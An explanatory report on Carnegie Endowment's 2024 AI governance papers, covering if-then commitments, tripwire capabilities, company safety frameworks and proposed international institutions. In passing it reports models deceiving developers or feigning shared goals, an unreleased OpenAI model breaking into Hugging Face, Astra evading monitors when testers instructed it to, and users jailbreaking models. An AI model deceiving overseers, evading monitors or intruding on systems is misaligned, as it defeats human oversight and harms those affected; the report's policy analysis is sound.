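# Carnegie Endowment's AI work in 2024: if-then commitments and international institutions

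## What did Carnegie publish on AI in 2024, and what prompted it?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank in Washington, D.C., founded in 1910. It has more than 200 experts, a second American office in California, and centers in Beirut, Berlin, Brussels, New Delhi and East Asia. Most of its work concerns diplomacy and security. In 2024 its researchers also published papers on how companies and governments could manage the risks of the most advanced AI systems, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The papers came from five parts of Carnegie: Carnegie California, Carnegie Europe, and the programs on Asia, on Global Order and Institutions, and on Technology and International Affairs. Carnegie takes no positions on public policy, so the papers express only their authors' views.

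The main pieces of 2024, with the question each author took up:

- March: Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Global Order and Institutions). Which overlapping international institutions could govern AI, if no single world agency will?
- July: Jon Bateman and colleagues, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Technology and International Affairs). Where do experts agree on whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download?
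- August: Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Technology and International Affairs). Who should tell governments what the science shows?
- August: Matt Sheehan, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Asia). Do Chinese elites share Western worries about advanced AI?
- September 13: Holden Karnofsky, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie California). Can companies promise now to have given protections in place if a model turns out to have a given dangerous capability?
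- October 7: Raluca Csernatoni, *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Carnegie Europe). Do international AI summits achieve anything?
- December 10: Karnofsky, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie California). Which capabilities should trigger those protections?
- December 16: Karnofsky, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Carnegie California). Should companies put out imperfect safety policies early and improve them as they go?

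### Bletchley and Seoul

Much of this agenda goes back to the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1–2, 2023, for ministers, AI executives and researchers. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes the declaration as a call for cooperation on safety and for developers to submit their most advanced models for testing. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The summit also set up a panel of experts to write an international scientific report on AI.

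Carnegie's president at the time, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, sat in the summit's closing session. A week later, in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that Carnegie staff had helped the British hosts behind the scenes by arguing for the scientific panel, sketching what an AI institute might look like, and pressing for tests before release. He called the result a major diplomatic achievement and described the declaration as a commitment that subjected advanced models to safety tests. CSIS's milder wording is safer to rely on, because a call on developers to submit their models does not oblige them to do so.

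His list of unresolved issues is more useful than his verdict. Someone still had to define the "tripwires" at which a model would face extra scrutiny. The scientific panel might become a permanent organization. Governments had to work out how to bring in China and the developing world. Within about a year, Carnegie authors had written about all three issues.

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit in Seoul on May 21–22, 2024. It was smaller and partly online, and its agenda covered "innovation" and "inclusivity" as well as safety. Critics thought the broader agenda diluted the series, and CSIS granted that the complaint had some merit. Still, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. Twenty-seven nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe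 AI risks*. Companies were responsible for the outcome that people still argue about.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu of China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates.

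AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It contains eight numbered promises, and the first four form a procedure:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It draws on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, here mainly of whether it is close to a dangerous capability.
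2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
3. It describes how it will stay below the thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by guarding unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model and remove its safeguards.
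4. It lays down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. "In the extreme", the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below the line.

In the other four promises, the companies agreed to invest in better methods, assign internal responsibility for carrying out the plan, be transparent with the public, and explain how outsiders are involved in checking the plan. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

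The wording gives companies a lot of discretion. A company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It can withhold sensitive commercial details and change its approach later if it gives public reasons. There is no penalty for breaking a promise, and no one is responsible for deciding whether a company has. But one sentence near the end makes the thresholds checkable in principle: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

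Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks of this sort, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul text to those frameworks. These companies needed to do little more to keep the pledge to publish, so the real test was whether the other thirteen would keep it.

### Csernatoni's objection

Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at Carnegie Europe who works on security and emerging technology, reviewed this record five months after the Seoul summit and concluded that a good deal of it was for show.

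Csernatoni begins her argument with the large number of initiatives. She lists twenty as examples, from the OECD's AI principles to a code of conduct at Microsoft, and classes only three as laws and binding regulations. She calls the situation an arms race, and means it fairly literally, because states, international organizations and technology companies compete to write the standards that suit them. The efforts overlap, and the most powerful players are best placed to shape the rules.

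She sees summits as a symptom of that competition, since governments gain standing by hosting them. The participants produce a symbolic declaration or voluntary promises, and the display of activity hides the lack of enforceable rules. She credits Bletchley as a first step and Seoul for the sixteen signatures, but observes that neither produced a binding agreement to pause high-risk development.

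She then argues that because nobody enforces voluntary norms, companies can "pick and choose which guidelines to follow", and that the rivalry for technological superiority pushes standards down. Military uses and mass surveillance worry her most, because governments as well as companies gain from the absence of rules there.

She wants each body to specialize. The Council of Europe would concentrate on human rights, the UN would focus on unequal access to AI, and the EU would promote its AI Act through other international organizations. Summits would deal with fast-moving, high-risk technology and push for binding treaties. Formal coordination would keep these bodies from duplicating one another's work.

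Csernatoni's diagnosis is easier to accept than her remedy. Her main example of a binding international agreement is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but she acknowledges that it sets only minimum standards, imposes vague duties, lacks a robust way to report or enforce compliance, and may not cover national security. She does not explain why a binding treaty that came out of a summit would do better, and she concedes that geopolitical competition may put a unified framework out of reach.

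### Did the pledges lead anywhere?

Most people who welcomed the Seoul commitments did not claim that voluntary promises were enough. Bengio, who leads the international scientific report, said in the UK government's press release that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the research group Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the pledges to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, also praised the commitments, so his view of them differed noticeably from that of one of Carnegie's fellows. Host governments choose supportive people to quote in their press releases, but these people's predictions can now be checked against evidence.

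Csernatoni acknowledges that voluntary commitments play "a crucial role" in the early stages of regulation, so the two sides are closer than her rhetoric suggests. They disagree about whether these commitments become rules or replace them.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the sixteen signatories after the February 2025 deadline. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully met them.

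Compliance then improved somewhat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which by December 2025 showed published frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies. Of the other six, Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Four more companies had signed since Seoul, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve of twenty. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

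Twelve is still a large increase from September 2024, when Karnofsky counted three companies with relatively detailed frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the twelve appeared in 2025. This fits the idea that a public promise with a date attached got companies to write frameworks, but does not prove it, since new laws were also pushing them to do so.

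The companies' written policies are often incomplete. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. The Seoul text covers both, but only six companies' policies do, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had reported that the first four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

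Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. This is a severe standard for a practice only a few years old, and it measures documents rather than conduct. It may be fairer to compare companies with what their peers have already done. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases like "may consider" applied to decisions as serious as a pause, which is close to the picking and choosing that Csernatoni had warned about.

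On regulation, though, Hendrycks and Garfinkel have the stronger case. Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules that now refer to such frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as one. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento have therefore turned part of what sixteen companies volunteered to do in Seoul into a legal duty for some of them, but no summit produced the binding treaty that Csernatoni wanted.

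### Paris and India

Csernatoni correctly predicted that the next summit, in Paris, would play down safety in favor of economic growth. French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics. The hosts dropped "safety" from the title, calling the meeting of February 10–11, 2025 the AI Action Summit, and its closing statement was about inclusive AI. Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, according to *International AI Safety Summits*, an unofficial wiki page, but the United States did not, and neither did Britain, which had started the series fifteen months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Paris a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The summit may have helped safety most by serving as the deadline for the Seoul frameworks.

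India took over as host for the February 2026 summit and chose "impact" as the theme. The summit names have shifted from safety to action to impact, in the direction Csernatoni predicted, though a theme is weak evidence of what delegates discuss.

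## How do if-then commitments work, and have they held?

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer names a dangerous capability that a future model might have, lists the protections that must be in place if a model turns out to have it, and agrees to delay development or release if they are not. The term comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, but the practice is a little older. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to define such policies and argue for them in public, and Anthropic announced the first one that September, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy.

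Karnofsky disclosed in the paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. In January 2025, a month after his two December papers, he joined Anthropic full-time to work mainly on its policy.

If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can still agree on them. Those who expect dangerous models soon also expect strong protections soon, while those who think such models will never arrive expect to pay for little beyond some testing. The AI policy newsletter Transformer welcomed the idea for this reason, but called for governments to force companies to write such commitments and keep them, without yet dictating what they contain.

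### The novice and the adviser

Karnofsky explains the idea using the example of an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those who do would want to. A capable enough model would give everyone else access to expert advice.

He defines the tripwire in terms of a user with a college education, no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He does not specify how much damage would count as catastrophic.

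The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. The deployment safeguards are of little use without secure storage, because a thief could remove them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests show that the model is near the tripwire.

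This was a demanding promise in 2024 because users could "jailbreak" any leading model, using certain patterns of dialogue to get it to break its rules. Nobody knew when researchers would solve that problem, so a company that made the promise was betting that they would solve it before models gained the capability.

### Testing for a tripwire

The ideal test would be an experiment. Researchers would give novices basic equipment, a search engine and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that, so Karnofsky describes cheaper substitutes:

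- Novices attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in.
- A human expert plays the part of the model over a chat service. This shows where novices get stuck, and researchers can turn the transcripts into automated tests.
- The model answers questions about biology and chemistry. Most tests in 2024 were of this kind.

A model that fails a question set is unlikely to be able to coach anyone through the real task, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. Question sets therefore provide little evidence about the danger once models can pass them. To address this, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within a year or so. A model that passed those might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test would be left to show it, so the developer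 should arguably act as if the danger were real.

A model may also pass a tripwire between two tests. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's 2023 plan to test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic also planned to set its tests to trip early, with a sixfold safety buffer.

The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose that a company tests its model each time effective compute grows fourfold, and that the model would become dangerous at 600 units. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at 100 units. In the worst case, the company tests at 99, finds nothing and keeps training until the next test at 396, which triggers with the model still a third short of the danger point. With a threefold buffer, the tests would trigger at 200, and a model that passed at 199 would not be tested again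 until 796, when it would already be dangerous.

The arithmetic works only if the company knows roughly where 600 is, which it can't measure in advance, and if capability grows fairly smoothly with compute. Better prompting or new tools can also make a finished model more capable without further training.

### Six candidates, and a case for haste

Karnofsky's December paper on tripwires extends the method to six capabilities:

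- advising a nonexpert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state program to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities
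- automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up

He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. The protections also had to be difficult to adopt, since a company can adopt easy ones without waiting for a tripwire. He left out fraud, for example, because banks would probably respond to the first incidents with better detection before the losses became enormous. He thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others.

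Companies have adopted only part of this list. Neither the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) nor the three tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) include persuasion. Anthropic's policy also has no cyber threshold.

The tripwires were admittedly rough. A week later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should treat safety policies like products, releasing an imperfect version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk from a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor core. AI has a much wider range of possible harms and no record of catastrophes, so risk management as mature as the nuclear industry's could take decades. He advised critics to worry less about rigor and more about how often companies revised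 their policies and whether they resolved the open questions.

I think that is a sensible way to learn.

 It is a poor way to bind anyone, because a company that is free to improve its policy is equally free to weaken it.

### The objections

Karnofsky concedes to his critics that voluntary pledges are unlikely to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Companies can learn what works while the commitments are voluntary, but he wants governments eventually to regulate companies more strictly than they would regulate themselves, probably with international coordination.

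He also accepts that no evaluation will fully rule out a capability. Testers can try hard to get the best performance out of a model, and a buffer leaves room for error. He acknowledges that this is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

The hardest objection is that if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will end up in front. Karnofsky's answer is an "escape clause", which lets a company abandon its commitments if someone who does not share them is close to building a more capable model. METR's suggested wording is stricter. The company would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky hoped that this situation was "not imminent". But in a close race there is nearly always a rival close behind, so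 the exception could easily apply most of the time.

Some critics instead imagine the if-then commitments that people might have written in 2020. They argue that a model deceiving its developers, or pretending to share their goals, would surely have been a reason to stop. Models have since done such things or come close, and development has continued, so these critics want companies to pause until safety researchers agree on protections. The argument is unfair as an accusation of broken promises, because nobody made those promises, and deception in a test is not by itself a capability that could cause billions of dollars in damage. It works better as a warning that people tend to change their limits as they get close to them.

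### The first thresholds

Karnofsky's 2024 paper included a tentative timetable. Over the next one to two years, more institutions would publish voluntary commitments. Formal standards and outside audits would then become more important, and governments could write regulations once the practices had matured, perhaps after about two years. The first step happened roughly as he hoped, since many more companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

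Anthropic provided an early test of whether a company would act on its framework. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution and without declaring that a model had definitely crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests could not show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky had described this weakness of question sets. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

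The "then" half of the promise worked better. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without the policy, which got many busy departments to cooperate on one public goal. He is less sure about security, where staff disagreed about whether the standard required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights.

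### Anthropic drops the pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer committed it to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It gave three reasons: the ambiguous tests made a weak case for action by others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. For example, RAND, a research organization, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

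Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without something like a pause. He argues that declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have done the company great damage, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not crossed it. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But this is a serious problem for if-then commitments in general, because stricter requirements create a stronger temptation to misjudge whether a threshold has been crossed.

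The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will maintain the ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publicly grade itself against a list of nonbinding safety goals. Stronger security against states is now a recommendation for the industry. The July 2026 version still includes a conditional pause. It applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

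In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new policy and ended with a more positive one. They pointed out that the old promise already had an exception, which the 2023 version limited to an "extreme emergency" and the second version extended to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They preferred that Anthropic honestly change its promise rather than leave in place one it would not keep. But they worried that the company would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

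Other critics saw a breach of trust. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the commitments. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objected that a promise its maker can change at any time is not a commitment, and a third complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the financial conflicts of interest.

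They also argued over the Carnegie paper. Karnofsky said the new policy did not contradict his writing, because he had always relied on regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. The paper partly supports him, but its basic definition includes a delay "if needed" with no exception based on what competitors do. The escape clause appears much later, as something a policy "can" contain, so a reader could reasonably have expected a company to stop.

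### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's framework has two main levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, and the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

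OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 18 it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also dealing with a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by another of its unreleased models, and had begun rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. By then the company had paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and had held back certain larger runs for longer. It released Astra on September 3.

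The protections were substantial. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Further filters backed up those refusals. Only a small group of testers could at first use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Automated monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers instructed it to.

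This is the clearest case so far of a company following the if-then sequence: a dangerous capability, a delay, new protections and then a release. It is less clear how much the tripwire contributed, because OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also set the threshold, tested the model, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient while it was rewriting the rules. The delay lasted weeks, consistent with Karnofsky's view that no leading company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

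### Auditors and laws

Outside audits began about when Karnofsky had suggested. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own thresholds, but the companies still decide whom to admit and on what terms, and METR helped invent the kind of policy whose results it now examines.

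Legislation came sooner than Karnofsky expected, in a modest form. With its RAISE Act, New York has joined the EU and California in requiring large developers to have safety frameworks. This approach resembles the first option Karnofsky offered policymakers in December 2024, which was to make companies publish their practices and leave the details to them. The companies therefore largely wrote the if-then duties in these frameworks. In 2026, Karnofsky wrote that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under given conditions.

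Companies have also begun to keep the documents they write to comply with the law separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. A company with two documents may be able to weaken the voluntary one without changing the one it wrote for regulators.

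Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. As of December 4, 2026, none of the three had become law.

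## Which international institutions did the authors propose, and what was built?

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single agency had faded. They instead expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping international institutions that deal with one problem, none with authority over the rest.

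Climate change is already governed by a group of institutions that nobody designed as a whole. They include a UN treaty, a scientific panel, funds for poorer countries, the G20 and a network of cities.

Klein and Patrick saw three advantages in this for AI. Institutions can divide the labor, so that one studies the science while another deals with military uses. Governments can open some bodies to every state, limit others to a small group of selected states, and give companies full membership in still others. Finally, work can begin with nonbinding agreements. They thought treaties would be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term.

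They also saw two drawbacks. With no one coordinating them, institutions duplicate each other's work, leave gaps and make it harder to hold governments accountable, a complaint Csernatoni also made later that year. And a government that dislikes one institution can turn to another or found a rival. They recommended shared principles to address the first problem and wide membership on some issues to address the second.

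Klein and Patrick themselves considered shared principles a weak remedy. Bodies as different as the G7 and China's foreign ministry had already agreed that AI should be "ethical", "trustworthy" and "safe", but the two authors warned that this agreement hid very different national rules.

### Four jobs and the institutions people wanted to copy

Klein and Patrick divided international AI governance into four functions. In the most useful part of their paper, they asked whether the institution people wanted to copy for each function would suit AI.

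The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for building scientific understanding. It takes no side on policy, which helps when governments regulate AI so differently. But outside experts review two drafts before governments edit and approve the final text, and a full assessment takes six to seven years. An AI report on that schedule would be out of date by the time it appeared. AI companies also hold much of the knowledge, so a panel would have to negotiate access to their latest models and would probably need their staff to help write reports that could lead to regulation of those companies. The authors suggested several smaller panels, like those of the ozone treaty, and a register of advances in civilian AI research to fill the gaps between reports.

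People cited the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping as models for setting AI standards. The aviation agency audits how countries apply its safety rules, and its members are expected to ban an offending airline from their airspace. The shipping agency also audits countries but has almost no means of enforcement. Each agency covers one industry, whereas AI, like electricity, is used across many and will need different standards in medicine, banking and transport. The agencies' members are also states, while private companies build most AI. Klein and Patrick preferred to make existing agencies competent in AI, and pointed to the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers are represented alongside governments.

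Sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries means deciding what conditions to attach. Global health funds such as Gavi, which helps low-income countries buy vaccines, leave recipients a good deal of freedom, but AI might be destabilizing in a way that vaccines are not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much stricter. It gives states access to civilian nuclear technology if they renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. That bargain held partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to restrict supply, so buyers had no alternative supplier. A country that dislikes Western conditions on AI could turn to China. The authors therefore expected moderate conditions, well short of the treaty's.

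They also noted that poorer countries supply data. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 requires those who use a country's genetic resources to share the benefits, and a similar agreement could compensate countries for their data. The difficulty is that international law treats natural resources as belonging to the state, and there is less agreement that data belong to it.

The fourth function, collective security, again raises the comparison with the IAEA. The agency's inspectors look for a few scarce materials and for programs so large that even governments struggle to hide them. But AI, apart from the most advanced chips, spreads easily, and the private companies that lead its development have little profit incentive to slow down. Export controls face the same problem, since chips are easier to stop at a border than algorithms. They also require Western governments to deny China technology while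 persuading it to behave responsibly. Klein and Patrick put more hope in modest steps, such as codes of conduct, hotlines like the one between Moscow and Washington, and early-warning systems. One of their models for early warning is the international search for asteroids, which governments maintain even though a disaster is very unlikely in any given year. The comparison makes AI diplomacy look somewhat easier than it is, because countries can gain an advantage over each other by building AI.

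### The club whose rules spread

Because worldwide agreements tend to set only the weak standards that every country will accept, Klein and Patrick expected advanced democracies to set higher standards among themselves and then try to spread them. Their main example is the Financial Action Task Force. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and later extended its work to the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It writes standards, checks countries' laws against them, and names those that do not cooperate.

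The task force is an informal body, but private banks do less business with countries it blacklists. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. A similar body for AI could rate countries and discourage companies from operating or investing where standards are low.

The authors warned that rivals such as the BRICS group, which includes Russia and China, could copy the method, and that poorer countries might see it as another set of rules that rich countries had written for them. The task force works because few countries can do without the big Western banks, but China has leading AI developers and a large market of its own, so a bad rating from a Western group would hurt it much less. The method looks better suited to stopping companies from moving to lightly regulated small countries than to restraining a major AI power.

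### A forecast, and the case for something stronger

Klein and Patrick expected governments to create a scientific body first, because that task is relatively technical. They thought common standards would take longer and agreement on collective security would be hardest. Sharing access would also be fraught, although poorer countries might gain leverage from the competition for their support.

Others wanted more central authority from the start. OpenAI's founders wanted an agency that could inspect, audit and restrict systems above a given level of capability. Some experts proposed a new UN agency for AI regulation, and Csernatoni wanted summits to push for binding treaties. The best argument for these proposals is the second drawback that Klein and Patrick themselves identified. If states can choose among institutions, the state that most needs restraining can choose the weakest one, or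 none. Klein and Patrick did not dispute that stronger institutions would be desirable, but they doubted that governments would agree to them soon.

Recent events have strengthened the case for binding limits more than they have shown how to get them. In December 2026, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* urged Britain to lead efforts toward global guardrails against losing control of AI, and said this would require the support of the United States and China. It proposed that Britain pursue this ambitious aim through its presidency of the G20, an existing minilateral group, which would still be working within the regime complex.

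### Why one scientific report could not do everything

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Carnegie published a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and others for an international scientific panel on AI safety modeled on the IPCC. The governments at Bletchley commissioned something quicker, a report on the risks of advanced AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

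Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) considered what should come next in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The paper grew out of a workshop that Carnegie and the University of Oxford held in July 2024, and its 24 authors did not all agree with every point. They admired the interim report but listed its limits. The report covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, and Ireland's representative objected that its tone was "excessively negative". Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. Britain alone set the procedures and gave Bengio full editorial control. The report's writers could not use confidential company data.

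A new institution could fix some of these problems, but only by making others worse:

- A broad report attracts countries that care more about the benefits of AI than its dangers, but it is slower, gives governments more to disagree about and may dilute the discussion of risk.
- Peer review makes a report more rigorous, but much of the newest research never goes through it, and companies keep much of the best data to themselves.
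- Governments that help write a report are more likely to accept it, but they may also soften it. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would spend several years producing a broad report on AI's benefits and risks. Governments would be closely involved, as they are in the IPCC, where they approve the summary line by line. This would be slow, but the negotiation would build relationships and political will. Independent scientists would produce the other report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would not control its findings.

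The two organizations could share advisers, hold joint events and sign an agreement under which the UN requested the annual report as evidence. The authors did not want to link them too closely, because a delay or dispute at the UN could then slow the scientists' work.

The annual report would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates: the new network of AI safety institutes; the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries; and the International Science Council, a nongovernmental organization of scientific bodies from around the world. "Robust" here means able to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

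| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had technical staff and close contact with companies, but they were young, their network had little structure, and China was not in it. The OECD had long experience producing annual expert reports, but it works by consensus among its members and was unlikely to include China as an equal. The Science Council had the broadest membership and the fewest ties to governments, but it often raises money project by project and might have had less influence with companies.

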